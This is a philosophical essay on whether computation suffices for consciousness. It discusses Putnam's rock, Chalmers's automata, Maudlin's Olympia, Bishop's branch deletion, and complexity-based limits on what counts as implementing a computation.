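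If this is right, the condition needs to be about influence more than location. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats the components of Chalmers's automata as variables in a causal model and examines what happens when we set one variable while leaving the rules for the others unchanged. Interventions on different variables should not interfere with one another. Two radio frequencies could pass this test while occupying the same space, but the drums would fail it unless someone cut the shaft. The test doesn't settle which groups of physical states may count as a variable, however, and a 2025 theorem about neural networks shows that interventions alone may exclude very little if every grouping is allowed.

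Sprevak would explain independence by what the physical features represent. This is awkward for a theory of consciousness because, if representation requires an interpreter, computation would again depend on one. Chalmers also deliberately keeps representation out of his account.

### Parts that record everything

Chalmers shows that a trivial mapping is still possible when the parts vary independently and are in separate places, if each part keeps a record of all the others. Suppose we replace the three lamps with three notebooks, and every second the contents of each notebook are replaced by a copy of all three. The notebooks don't follow the rules for the lamps, but each now contains the whole history of the system, so we can work out from it what value the lamp in that position should have and label the notebook accordingly. If we swap in a notebook with a different history, a second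 later all three will contain the new mixture, and we can again give each the label that the rules require. As with the strip of paper, this way of labelling makes every strong conditional true.

The difficulty is that the notebooks grow too quickly. Three notebooks triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times their original length. With more components, the growth is faster. Chalmers calculates that an imitation of a brain would reach the edge of the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's activity. The notebooks could stay small if they kept only the values that the rules give, but then they would follow the rules and the implementation would be genuine.

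Chalmers's calculation assumes that a longer record needs a proportionally larger object, which would be false if a continuous quantity could store endless digits. Shagrir cites a 1990 result by Christopher Moore, who showed that a single particle bouncing between mirrors could carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, with the digits of its position serving as the tape. Such a system could hold a longer record without getting larger. Chalmers can't object to continuous systems in general, because he uses them when he wants a clock that never runs out. But he can reply that the strong conditionals must be reliable, and that in any real object a slight disturbance would scramble all but the first few digits.

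### Scheutz on grouping

Scheutz (2001) holds in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?* that the important constraint is on how we group physical states, a question Chalmers chose not to pursue. Without such a constraint, Scheutz argues, even simple, finite, deterministic systems may count as implementing complex or infinite computations. Shagrir adds that if we are allowed to group a rock's quantum states however we like, the rock might even implement the combinatorial-state automaton that is supposed to constitute a mind. The explosion of the notebooks and the failure of the drums don't strictly rule this out, because each concerns a particular way of constructing a false implementation. Chalmers claims that any Putnam-style construction must explode, but his argument is a sketch and depends on his assumption about storage.

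Scheutz's remedy is to choose a physical theory first and use its groupings. Circuit theory, for example, already specifies which voltages belong together. Relative to a theory, each system has a characteristic automaton that captures its causal structure, and the system implements only automata no more complex than that one. A rock would implement only very simple automata under a theory of ordinary large objects. Shagrir thinks this works well for computer scientists, who can choose a theory that suits their purposes, but helps functionalists less. Functionalists are trying to explain what it is to have a mind, so they cannot use the fact that people have minds as a reason to choose a theory on which people are complex and rocks are simple.

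Shagrir is more sympathetic to Peter Godfrey-Smith's proposal that the microstates grouped under one label must be physically similar. This requirement would exclude the rock's contrived states without referring to minds. But it relies on an objective standard of similarity. Chalmers doubted that a suitable one existed, so he set the issue of contrived states aside.

Scheutz's definition also allows two systems to count as computationally equivalent when each can match the other's transitions step by step, even if their causal structures differ. Scheutz thinks this doesn't undermine the view that cognition is computation, but he leaves open what it means for functionalism. It matters for consciousness because Chalmers treats a system's computational organisation as a description of its causal organisation. If systems with the same computational organisation can differ in their causal organisation,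 a functionalist has to decide which of the two experience depends on.

### Brown on the automata themselves

In 2012 the *Journal of Cognitive Science* held a symposium on Chalmers's *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. Scheutz contributed *What It Is Not to Implement a Computation*, another critical analysis of Chalmers's notion of implementation. Brown (2012) questioned whether combinatorial-state automata are a model of computation in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*.

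Brown complains that Chalmers's automata are too powerful. A component's rule may be any function of the whole previous state, so an automaton could hold two long numbers in its components and replace them with their product in a single step, without working through the multiplication. Unless Chalmers adds restrictions, such automata can also "compute" functions that no computer could, because he allows vectors of infinite length, and a rule defined over those need not be one that any program can follow. Brown also says that the automata do not make it clear which algorithm a system is using.

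Sprevak makes a similar point. A Turing machine separates the data on its tape from the mechanism that reads it, and it can reach a distant square only by passing over the squares in between. Translating it into a combinatorial-state automaton loses the distinction between tape and mechanism, because both become entries in one long list. Miłkowski (2011) objects for a different reason. He thinks the automata are too narrow for the behavioural sciences because they leave out properties of the physical process, such as its timing.

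These complaints count against Chalmers's attempt to use the automata as a general theory of computation, but they do less to revive the argument about rocks. If the speed of a process or the separation of data from control matters to consciousness, a functionalist can add it to the requirements, which makes it harder for a rock to qualify.

Brown's remaining objection is more serious. He suggests that finite combinatorial-state automata without inputs have trivial implementations very similar to the ones they were meant to exclude. The drums show why these automata are vulnerable. With no inputs and finitely many states, their whole course is fixed at the start, so one can prepare each part's behaviour in advance and keep the parts in step. A functionalist can exclude the drums by requiring that every combination of the parts' states be possible and evolve correctly, including combinations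 that never occur. Chalmers's attempt to handle the paralysed patient without inputs therefore depends entirely on this requirement that the parts be independent. He can still use his other answer, which counts stimulation of the patient's visual cortex as an input.

### What the rock still implements

Putnam's theorem remains almost true of automata without inputs or parts. A functionalist can accept this by denying that implementing any such automaton is enough for a mind. Automata with inputs but without parts are a harder problem, because anything with the right behaviour, a dial and a record of its inputs implements every such automaton that produces that behaviour. So the computation C in the objection must have internal structure. If its components must also be physically independent, nobody has shown that an ordinary rock implements it.

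Chalmers cannot use a definition to exclude the ever-growing set of notebooks. One could accept that a system so vast contains every computation, as Borges's Library of Babel contains every possible book. Whether it would also contain minds depends on how strong the sufficiency thesis is. If the thesis is only a law of nature, it does not apply to objects that the laws of nature forbid, but if it holds in every possible world, the notebooks would be conscious in any world with room for them.

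Chalmers would prefer to say that these systems do not implement the computation. He suggests, but does not develop, two possible requirements. One is that each formal transition have a uniform causal mechanism behind it, rather than a patchwork of unrelated ones. The other is that each part's state be causally relevant to what the system does. The first would also need an objective way to tell a uniform mechanism from a patchwork, which is close to the distinction between natural and unnatural states that he had hoped to avoid.

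## Can states a system never enters affect its experience?

Chalmers's strong conditionals distinguish a computer from a rock by what each would have done if its state or input had been different. But two systems can do the same things for five minutes and differ only in what they would have done. If only one of them satisfies the conditionals, a computational functionalist may have to say that only that one is conscious, and that the difference lies entirely in events that never happened. Dropping the conditionals avoids this result, but then the rock again counts as implementing the computation.

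*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a survey that classifies objections to consciousness in digital machines, describes computation as "counterfactually loaded": it depends on what would have happened, while consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. The survey gives this problem the lowest of its three degrees of force, because it counts against computational functionalism but a computer might still be conscious for some reason other than its computational structure. The survey's example is a logic gate that computes AND or OR depending on how we read its voltages. This illustrates the problem poorly, because the gate would have responded to other inputs in the same way on either reading. A better example would be two devices that behave alike on the inputs they receive but would have behaved differently on others.

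### A toothache played back

Suppose a device records when each of a patient's neurons fires during a five-minute toothache. Surgeons later cut every connection between the neurons and fit each one with a cartridge that makes it fire at the recorded times. The neurons then fire in the same pattern as before, though none of them affects any other. Does the patient have the toothache again?

Arnold Zuboff invented the cartridges in "The Story of a Brain" (1981), and later in the story he scatters the neurons across the universe. If experience depended only on the pattern of firing, the toothache would continue even with the neurons that far apart.

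Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, thinks such a replay is no problem for a computational functionalist. In the original brain, neuron B fired because neuron A did, and B would not have fired if A hadn't. With the cartridges in place, B fires regardless of what A does, so the neurons are no longer running the same program. Campero and colleagues borrow the philosopher Colin Klein's comparison to a videotape of his life, which could go through the right sequence of states without computing anything. Maudlin's own example is harder to dismiss, because it restores all the counterfactuals that a replay lacks and adds almost no activity.

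### Olympia

Maudlin argues that a computational functionalist is committed to three claims that cannot all be true. The first is the computational sufficiency thesis, which implies that anything running the right program on the right data has, say, a toothache. The second is that nothing is conscious unless it carries out a nontrivial computation. The third, which he calls the supervenience thesis, is that two systems with exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experience during it. He supports this thesis by pointing out that we can say when a toothache occurs. If it exists entirely between 12:00 and 12:05, an object that has no causal contact with the brain in those five minutes should not affect whether it occurs.

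He does not object to strange materials, and grants that for all he knows a system of water pipes could have a toothache. He wants to find the machine that could run the program with the least physical activity. He also rules out trivial mappings, so a rock lying on a table does not count as changing state merely because the time changes from 12:00 to 12:01.

Maudlin starts with an ordinary clockwork machine, Klara, that runs the toothache program. Klara is a Turing machine whose tape is a row of water troughs. A full trough represents one digit and an empty trough the other. At each step, Klara checks a trough, fills or empties it if the program requires, changes its internal state and moves to another trough.

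A second machine, Olympia, imitates this one run. Maudlin rearranges the troughs into the order in which Klara visits them. If Klara visits a trough twice, he puts a trough in each place and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together. An arm with a hose then moves along the row and does to each trough what Klara did at that step, whether that was pouring in water, knocking out the drain plug or doing nothing. The arm makes every change to the tape that Klara made, but it would go through the same motions whatever the troughs contained. A functionalist can safely say that the arm by itself computes nothing of interest and has no toothache.

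Maudlin then adds machinery to restore the counterfactuals. He puts a float in every trough and latches it at the level the water will have when the arm arrives. A complete copy of Klara stands beside the trough, already in the state Klara was in at that step, with a wooden block between its gears to stop it from running. A chain connects the block to the float. The arm opens each latch as it passes. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays still. Otherwise, the float moves and the chain pulls out the block, so this copy of Klara takes over the program and the arm stops. One more copy waits at the end of the row to carry on after the arm has finished. A run with 101 visits to troughs therefore needs 102 copies of Klara.

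Olympia counts as being in a certain state of the program if a running copy of Klara is in that state, or if the arm is passing a trough where Klara was in that state. Under this definition, Olympia does what the program requires on every possible tape, so it satisfies the counterfactual requirement. On the sufficiency thesis, it therefore has a toothache. Yet none of the 102 copies moves during the toothache. The only events are the arm travelling along the row, water flowing and latches opening.

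Finally, Maudlin hangs a thin strip of metal between the gear teeth of every copy, touching nothing. If a wooden block came out, the gears would jam on the metal. Olympia would now go wrong on other tapes, so it no longer runs the program, and the functionalist has to say that the toothache has gone. But the arm, the water and the latches do exactly what they did before. In another version, the chains rust over many runs until they would snap if a float pulled on them. From then on, the functionalist has to say that there is no toothache, although no float pulls on the chains during these runs.

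One might reply that the physical activity differs simply because the counterfactuals differ. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball machine. If we remove some pins that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path and a physicist would explain that path in the same way, even though a different push would now send the ball somewhere new. The example is convincing about the ball's motion, but it leaves open whether experience depends only on what physically happens.

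Klein notes in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin's argument doesn't require Putnam's theorem or anything like it. Maudlin assumes that a suitable counterfactual requirement excludes rocks, and his argument concerns the unwelcome consequences of that requirement.

Maudlin also applies the argument to brains. Suppose perfect recordings of a person's neurons during two periods match exactly, but between the periods somebody cut a synapse that played no part in either. He says a functionalist would have to consider that the person may have been conscious during the first period but not the second. This seems too strong, because cutting one idle synapse changes few counterfactuals, and a functionalist can say that the computation needed for the experience does not include them. But if counterfactuals matter at all, enough such cuts must make a difference.

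### Deleting the unused branches

Bishop reaches a similar conclusion by simplifying the program that controls his supposedly conscious robot until almost nothing is left. Under Putnam's mapping, a counter or a rock goes through the same series of states as the robot does on fixed inputs. *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds* (Bishop, 2004) uses a cup of tea as an example, and *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) extends the conclusion to clouds, rivers and the economy.

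Douglas Hofstadter dismissed a similar mapping of Searle's as "not science", because we can make it only after the program has run. Bishop answers that we could run the robot twice, from the same starting state and with the same inputs. We would then have the mapping before the second run, and our having it could hardly affect what the robot experiences.

The more serious objection is that the tea would not have responded correctly to other inputs. To answer it, Bishop imagines a robot looking at a red square and reporting its colour. The robot's program contains many instructions such as "if the input is greater than 0, go from state A to state B; otherwise, go from A to C". During the chosen period the input at this point is 1, so the robot never goes to C. An engineer can replace the instruction with "go from A to B", and the robot will behave just as before. The engineer does the same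 at every other branch, one at a time, until the program is a list of states with no branches.

Suppose the first robot sees bright red and the last sees nothing. Then the red either disappears suddenly at some deletion or fades through pink. Bishop finds both implausible, because in each case the experience changes when the engineer removes instructions the robot was never going to carry out. He calls this a form of dualism. He adds that inserting nonsense instructions the robot could never reach should then affect its experience too. He concludes that the first and last robots have the same experience, and that if they are conscious, the tea is too.

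He modelled this on an argument Chalmers made for the opposite side. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do the same job. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. If the silicon brain had no qualia, then at some point during the replacement the person would have faded qualia, seeing faint pink while sincerely reporting bright red. They would be as rational and attentive as ever, yet completely wrong about their own experience. Chalmers thinks this so implausible that he concludes the silicon brain has the same experiences as the original.

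Both arguments use a gradual series to rule out sudden and gradual loss, but they keep different things constant. Every brain in Chalmers's series would respond to any stimulus as the original would. In Bishop's series, each robot can respond correctly to fewer inputs than the one before, and the last would report red even if we showed it a green square. As the series goes on, it becomes less natural to describe the robot as a rational mind that is mistaken about what it sees. So Bishop can't use Chalmers's reason for thinking that qualia don't fade, and has to rely on the claim that unused instructions make no difference to experience. A functionalist who accepts the strong conditionals denies that claim.

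Chalmers objected, in conversation with Bishop, that the last robot in Bishop's series is insensitive to its input and acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop replied with a robot whose frame store, the memory that holds the image from its camera, has stuck on red. This robot also reports red whatever is in front of it, but its program is intact and reads the same numbers as it would if the robot were looking at something red, so it presumably has something like a red hallucination. I think the comparison fails because the damaged robot would report green if someone wrote a green image into its frame store, and the last robot would not. A functionalist who treats stimulation of the visual cortex as a paralysed patient's input can likewise treat the contents of the frame store as the damaged robot's input.

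Deleting a branch also changes what physically happens. Under the original instruction, the processor compares the input with 0 before going to B. The new instruction involves no comparison, so the engineer has removed part of the actual run along with the unused state C. Bishop could avoid this by keeping all the comparisons and wrecking only the instructions that follow C. But then the last robot would still examine its inputs at every step, which is far more than a counter does. Maudlin's strips of metal avoid this problem because they touch nothing.

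Even if the last robot is conscious, it doesn't follow that the tea is. The robot goes through its states because of how the parts of its processor act on each other. The tea goes through the same sequence only if we group its states to fit. Deleting unused instructions could show at most that they don't matter, and someone who accepted that could still hold that consciousness requires the right kind of parts and causes.

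### Could a toothache be like the safety of a bridge?

The most direct reply to Maudlin is to reject the supervenience thesis and say that experience depends on a system's dispositions as well as its activity. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped. On this view, the patient whose neurons run from cartridges has no toothache, because the neurons have lost their dispositions to affect one another.

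Maudlin asks how Olympia could "know" that the metal is there, and Bishop suspects that unused code would have to influence the robot by some nonphysical means. A defender of dispositions need not accept either description. A bridge used only by cyclists can rust until it is no longer safe for lorries, yet carry the cyclists exactly as before. No signal has to travel from the rust to the cyclists for this to happen. If a toothache depends on dispositions, it can stop in the same way when Olympia's chains become too weak. Chalmers, who holds that laws of nature connect a system's functional organisation with its experience, could add that such laws could involve dispositions as easily as events.

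But a toothache happens to the patient at a particular time, so it doesn't seem to be like the safety of a bridge. Maudlin thinks this makes consciousness different from intelligence, which plausibly does depend on how someone would handle other problems. Suppose we add a monitor to every cartridge in the replay. It does nothing as long as the neurons keep to the recording, but if anything went wrong, it would restore the severed connections, with every neuron in the correct state. The patient would have the toothache if the monitors worked but not if they were broken, even though in both cases they do nothing for the full five minutes.

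Campero and colleagues report Klein's point that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active, not ones that would have stayed idle. This fits the view that experience depends on activity, but it is weak evidence against a role for dispositions, because a drug that stops neurons from firing changes both what the brain does and what it would do. How anaesthetics work is also far from clear. Klein mentions that xenon, a chemically inert gas, removes consciousness at high concentrations.

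A stronger point in favour of dispositions is that inactivity is often part of how a brain or network normally works. Campero and colleagues note that an artificial neuron carries information even when it does not fire. Its silence matters because the rest of the network would have behaved differently if it had fired. The same is true of Olympia's idle copies of Klara before Maudlin adds the metal, since the arm would have stopped if one of them had started. It is therefore harder than it first appears to count silent neurons as part of the activity behind an experience while excluding the idle copies. Maudlin can still answer that a silent neuron belongs to a network in which other neurons are exchanging signals, whereas nothing in Olympia's clockwork moves.

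A functionalist who accepts that unused parts of a system can affect its experience also gives up a familiar argument that a silicon brain could be conscious. People who make this argument often ask how it could matter whether neurons or chips carry the signals if the pattern of signals is the same. Maudlin points out that someone who believes an untouched strip of metal can remove a toothache can't treat it as obvious that the material makes no difference.

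### Klein's dispositional account

In 2008 Klein tried to keep both computational functionalism and the claim that experience depends on activity. On his account, a system computes through changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that implements the computation, and these changes exercise the material's dispositions. Machinery that takes no part in the changes is superfluous, so a system can run a program on some inputs even if it could not run it on all of them.

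This removes the odd effect of the metal strips, because the idle copies of Klara are irrelevant to what Olympia computes, whether or not they would jam. It also seems to give a sensible result for the replay. When a neuron fires because of its cartridge, it exercises a disposition to respond to the cartridge and not to its neighbours. The neurons are therefore not carrying out the original computation, with or without monitors.

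But Klein has to say which dispositions an active part needs. Suppose neuron B fires because A fires. If B must also be able to stay silent when A is silent, experience still depends on something that did not happen, and the problem has only moved from the idle copies of Klara to the inside of a working neuron. If B does not need that ability, we can remove it from every neuron in turn. We end up with something like a row of dominoes, in which each event triggers the next and only one series of events is possible. It is then unclear why a long enough row of dominoes would not have the toothache too.

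Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, also argues that Klein's attempt fails. He thinks Maudlin and Bishop have identified a real conflict between avoiding panpsychism and holding that experience depends on physical activity.

### Causes that actually operate

Maudlin uses the story of Olympia to argue that running a program is not enough for consciousness. He still thinks computational structure may be necessary, and he accepts that a brain made of silicon, or of tanks and pipes, might be conscious. In his view, the parts of the system must also cause changes in one another through processes that actually take place, as when one neuron sends an impulse to another.

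This requirement rules out a toothache in every version of the replay. The patient has no toothache because the cartridges make the neurons fire, and adding monitors that never act doesn't change that. Olympia has no toothache either, with or without the metal, because the water level in one trough has no effect on what the arm does at the next. Maudlin regards the requirement as closer to the original idea of functionalism, that the processes behind behaviour matter as well as the behaviour itself.

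Computational functionalists can adopt the requirement only by building it into their definition of implementation. They could use Chalmers's suggestion that each formal transition should have a uniform causal mechanism. Olympia's transitions come from the arm on one tape and from any of 102 separate clockworks on others. Under this definition, Olympia would not implement the program, so it would not be a counterexample to the sufficiency thesis.

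The same problem arises for Klara, whose mechanism is perfectly uniform, so excluding Olympia is not enough. Suppose we hang strips of metal beside only the gears that will not turn during the toothache run, so that Klara would malfunction on other tapes. If the strong conditionals must still hold for the whole program, the toothache disappears, even though every moving part moves as before.

To preserve Klara's toothache, the functionalist has to relax the conditionals for idle parts while still requiring the active parts to cause one another's changes. The replayed brain still has no toothache under this account. Whether the rock has one depends on whether its state a, an arbitrary collection of physical conditions, can count as a cause of its equally arbitrary state b. If it can, the relaxed account again implies that the rock has a toothache.

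## Can contrived mappings be excluded for their complexity?

We can match Putnam's rock to a different program by changing only the list of physical conditions that count as each state. The program's structure therefore seems to come from the mapping rather than the rock. So a functionalist could try to disqualify the mapping for being too complicated, without first deciding whether such a list of conditions could be a cause.

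### How long is the list?

Suppose a program runs for a billion steps on a computer with a million bits of state. To match a rock to this run, the mapping has to supply a million bits for each of a billion intervals. That is 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, and a run twice as long needs twice as many. A mapping for the computer itself is much smaller. It has to specify only where the machine keeps each bit and which voltages count as 1. Even at a hundred bits per location, that comes to about 10^8 bits, and it stays the same however long the program runs.

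Requiring a fixed decoder already rules out many contrived mappings. In a blog post on the triviality argument, Antognini imagines a hot iron bar in which each atom's magnetic moment flips randomly between up and down. A huge number of observers look at the bar, each using a different code. One reads "up" as 1 except in the first atom, another reads it as 1 except in the second, and so on through every combination. Antognini concludes that some observer will find the bar running a conscious being's program. But if each observer must keep to one code, each bit in the program needs an atom in the bar that happens to flip in the right order. For a run of a hundred steps, a bar of about a hundred tonnes would probably contain a match for any given bit. A thousand steps would require around 10^300 atoms, and the visible universe has only about 10^80. Observers can avoid this limit by changing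 codes during the run, but then their list of changes grows with the run, as Putnam's list does.

Length is a poor measure on its own, however, because a long list can have a short description. If the rock has a clock in it, the rule "When the clock shows n, the rock is in whatever state the program reaches after n steps" covers a run of any length. The rule has to include the program and its starting data, which a real computer stores internally, but it doesn't grow unless new inputs keep arriving. But to find the label for the billionth state, we have to run the program for a billion steps ourselves, and observing the rock doesn't reduce that work.

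### The waterfall that plays chess

Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, turns this into a test. His example is Niagara Falls, where the laws of physics take each possible starting state of the water to a different final state. If we label three starting states 1, 2 and 3, and their final states 3, 1 and 2, in that order, the waterfall has computed the function that takes 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2. With more states and different labels, it computes good moves from chess positions.

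To play chess with the waterfall, someone would need one procedure for turning a position into a starting state of the water and another for reading a move off the final state. With a chess computer, both procedures are far easier than choosing a move. A child who knows only the names of the squares can type in a position and read the answer. With the waterfall, Aaronson thinks the procedures would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem themselves. He conjectures that for any chess program with access to a waterfall, there is another that plays equally well without it, using similar time and memory. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would depend on the physics of waterfalls, but it is hard to see how the water could help.

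The test only works if the person using the system is less capable than the system is supposed to be. Someone who can already add gains little from the adder with two input wires, so by this standard the adder might not count as adding. Complexity theorists had the same difficulty when they tried to define the hardest problems among those that a computer can solve reasonably fast. If a problem counts as hardest whenever access to its solutions would let a fast program solve all the others, then every problem in the class qualifies, because a fast program can solve the others anyway. One standard remedy is to allow the program only a tiny working memory. Aaronson applies the same reasoning to the waterfall. He argues that calling a chess computation equivalent to a waterfall simulation is meaningless unless we can translate between them by means too weak to solve either problem.

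This test excludes some systems that strong conditionals allow. To label one of Chalmers's ever-growing notebooks, for example, we have to rerun the computation from the history written in it. But the test can't replace the conditionals. A complete recording of a brain passes the test if we ask only about the run that was recorded, because reading the recording takes much less computation than simulating the brain.

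Help and usefulness seem to bring the observer back in, since a thing is useful to somebody. Some philosophers don't mind this. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, lists seven kinds of constraint on implementation, finds none clearly best, and proposes instead that a system implements a computation only relative to a way of regarding it that the context makes salient. In the same way, a pile of playing cards counts as fifty-two or as one, depending on whether we are counting cards or packs. This may be all that computer science needs, but whether a patient is in pain doesn't depend on what anyone is discussing. Aaronson's test is better suited to consciousness because it mentions no actual user. Whether there is an efficient procedure for getting chess moves out of a waterfall is a question of mathematics and physics.

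It is less clear why the difficulty of reading a system should matter to whether the system feels anything. I think the functionalist's best answer is that the difficulty is evidence of whether the structure is in the system or in the decoder. If a very weak decoder gets the right states out of a system in every possible case, the system must be supplying the structure, because the decoder can't. But a system could have the structure and still be very hard to read.

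### Must the states be alike?

The other common proposal is Godfrey-Smith's requirement that physical conditions with the same label be similar in kind. In the adder, all the voltages that count as 1 lie between 5 and 10 volts. Putnam's groupings ignore similarity. The rock's condition barely changes between just before 12:01 and just after, yet Putnam assigns the earlier condition to a and the later one to b.

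Godfrey-Smith argued for a restriction of this sort in 2009, after constructing a triviality argument that avoids several earlier replies. Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, explains the argument with Godfrey-Smith's example of a vending machine that takes 5c and 10c coins and sells Coke for 15c. The machine has three states, depending on whether it holds nothing, 5c or 10c. A bucket of water then replaces the machine. Each coin dropped in puts the water into a condition it has never been in before and sends out a unique pattern of ripples. A specially built interface detects the ripples and delivers the Coke.

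| Coins so far | none | 5c | 10c | 5c, 5c | 5c, 10c | 10c, 5c | 10c, 10c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label for the water | empty | 5c | 10c | 10c | empty | empty | empty |
| Interface delivers | – | nothing | nothing | nothing | Coke | Coke | Coke and 5c |

The labels are right for every sequence of coins, including those nobody inserts. Chalmers's strip of paper could also make the labels right for every sequence, but it didn't give a rock the right behaviour. Godfrey-Smith claims that with a suitable interface, any sufficiently complex system would behave just like an intelligent agent. Its internal states would also map onto the agent's, so a functionalist could no longer use internal organisation to tell the two apart.

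After a hundred coins there are 2^100 possible histories, or about 10^30, and the interface has to respond correctly to the ripples from each. Unless it stores a table of that size, it has to work out from the ripples how much money has gone in. In that case the interface does the vending machine's computation, and the bucket only keeps a record of the coins.

Godfrey-Smith himself calls for a limit on which physical states may be "disjoined and mapped to each formal state". In an ordinary vending machine, all the conditions labelled "empty" might have a lever in the same position, but the four "empty" conditions of the water have no more in common with one another than with the others in the table. The limit is compatible with the functionalist view that minds can be made of different materials, because it compares states only within a single system. Firing neurons must resemble other firing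 neurons, and high voltages other high voltages, but neurons needn't resemble chips.

Even so, real systems often break the rule. A laptop may store the same bit as a charge in one place and a magnetised spot in another, and a person can remember a telephone number for fifty years while the brain cells involved age. Chalmers doubted that any objective line between natural and unnatural states could exclude contrived mappings, and these cases support him if we want a line. But there may still be an objective difference of degree between a laptop's two ways of storing a bit and the thousands of unrelated conditions in state a.

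Schiller tries to avoid judging similarity at all. On Schiller's constraint, two physical conditions count as the same computational state only if we could swap them without disturbing the organisation of the whole. Suppose somebody built the bucket's interface to handle three coins. After two coins, we put the water into a condition it would normally reach only after the third. The next coin makes ripples that the interface has no entry for, so somebody would have to rebuild it. But this seems to be a shortcoming of that particular interface. If it had entries for longer sequences, the water would continue from a different point among its possible histories, where the labels are also correct.

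### Simple in which language?

Antognini expects that a definition requiring mappings to be simple will lose the objectivity of the original, because there is no clear metric for simplicity. Millhouse (2019) proposes one in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*. By this metric, if two interpretations of a system both get the counterfactuals right, we should prefer the one with the lower Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that specifies it.

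That length depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount, because a program in one general-purpose language can be converted to another by adding a translator of fixed length. Aaronson uses this to weaken Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word for things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. In a language with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" but no "green", it takes a clumsy phrase to say that emeralds are green. But its speakers could define "green" once and reuse the definition, so their odd vocabulary would matter less the more they had to describe.

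A defender of the rock might likewise invent a language in which "state a" is a basic word. But to make the whole list for the billion-step run short, the language would need up to 10^15 bits of vocabulary, and that vocabulary wouldn't cover the next step. So no language can keep a list short if the list grows forever. This argument helps less with a five-minute toothache, whose list is finite, because for any finite list some language makes it short. The result about translators doesn't show that this language is the wrong one.

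Aaronson accepts that some concepts go "against the grain of the world", and thinks that why they do is a question more about the world than about our concepts. A functionalist can take the same view and measure simplicity in the vocabulary of physics, using terms such as charge, distance and energy. Simplicity then depends on naturalness, so Chalmers's doubt applies to both. But someone who sees no objective difference between a range of voltages and Putnam's list will also struggle to explain why we should expect the next emerald to be green rather than grue. Most of us think that expectation can be justified, even if we can't say how.

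### A computation that nobody can read

Similarity and complexity criteria can lead to opposite conclusions. Cryptographers have known since 2009 how to run any program on encrypted data without decrypting it, a technique called fully homomorphic encryption. Suppose a server uses it to simulate a brain with a toothache. For each bit an ordinary simulation would store, the server stores a string of thousands of digits, and a great many different strings can represent the same bit. The server combines these strings in a way that guarantees the decrypted result will match the original program's output.

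To anyone without the key, the server's memory looks like noise, and collecting more recordings may not help. Aaronson notes that if the assumptions behind modern cryptography are sound, some patterns would take too much computation to learn, however much data we have. Yet the server differs from the rock, because its encrypted states would have changed as the program requires if someone had supplied a different encrypted input. Each stored string also affects only the strings it should, through ordinary circuits.

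The similarity requirement seems to exclude this server, since the strings that stand for "this neuron is firing" have nothing in common that a physicist would notice. The complexity test includes it, provided the test requires only that an efficient decoder exist, even if nobody has it. The key is short, and decrypting a state with it takes far less computation than simulating the brain. Including the server seems right for a computational functionalist. If the ordinary simulation feels pain, it would be strange for the encrypted one not to, and stranger still for its pain to end when someone destroys the last copy of the key.

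But we can make the decoder gradually longer. Suppose the server switches to a new random key every hour, then every minute, then every second. A decoder that lists the keys gets longer with each switch, while the simulation runs much as before. The extreme case is the one-time pad, which hides each bit by combining it with a random bit used only once. A fresh pad for each of a billion million-bit states takes 10^15 bits, exactly as many as the rock's list. It also gives just as much freedom, because we can choose a pad that decodes any series of states into any other. A recording of the server's states under such a pad would be no better than the rock. Yet the server that changes keys every second is still computing, and it is hard to believe that its toothache gets fainter as the decoder gets longer.

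### Weights instead of a cut-off

Any limit on complexity will admit some mappings and exclude others that are only slightly more complex, yet such a small difference doesn't seem enough to decide whether a system is conscious. Every physical theory of consciousness faces a similar difficulty, because it has to explain how experience can end when an anaesthetist gradually increases a dose. Gradual changes can have abrupt effects, as when cooling water freezes. But interactions between molecules explain freezing, and nobody has suggested what would happen inside a system when its shortest decoder passes a certain length.

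In *How to Interpret a Physical System as a Mind*, on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik proposes counting every interpretation of a system, however contrived, but giving more weight to simpler ones. If an interpretation takes K bits to specify, its weight might be proportional to 2^-K, so that ten extra bits divide the weight by 1,024. He would also reduce the weight of interpretations that are unreliable or get the counterfactuals wrong. To find how much a system matters morally, we multiply the value of each computation by the weight of the interpretation under which the system performs it, and add up the results. The interpretation of the rock as having a toothache still counts, but if it requires a list of 10^15 bits, its weight is too small to matter.

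Tomasik points out that the formula strongly favours very simple computations. If we call everything before noon "first" and everything after noon "second", any object implements an automaton that changes state once, and this interpretation takes very few bits to specify. If interpreting a brain as a brain takes only a thousand bits more, that interpretation's weight is smaller by a factor of about 10^301. For human toothaches to matter more than changes from "first" to "second", they would have to be at least that many times as valuable. Tomasik suggests that the value of simple computations may be small enough for this, or that we might accept that simple processes, which occur everywhere in physics, matter more than we do.

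He also considers weighting interpretations as scientists weigh theories, by both their simplicity and how well they predict the system's behaviour. The simplest interpretations then don't automatically get the most weight. But if we observe the system for long enough, the interpretation with the most weight may be the laws of physics. Those laws describe a brain's behaviour well, but the functionalist was looking for something that a brain could share with a computer.

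Tomasik accepts such results because he doesn't believe there is a further fact about consciousness that the weights could misrepresent. He compares being conscious to being a table. Any large block of wood contains the shape of a table if we carve it out in imagination, but nobody infers that being a table isn't a matter of structure. We call some things tables because the description fits them easily, and he thinks we attribute minds in the same way. A weight of one in a million is harder to understand for someone who believes that the paralysed patient either feels the incision or doesn't. If the weight is the probability that the patient is in pain, there must be a fact about whether the patient is in pain, and the formula doesn't specify what that fact consists in. If the weight measures how much pain there is, then the rock is also in pain, though to an extremely small degree.

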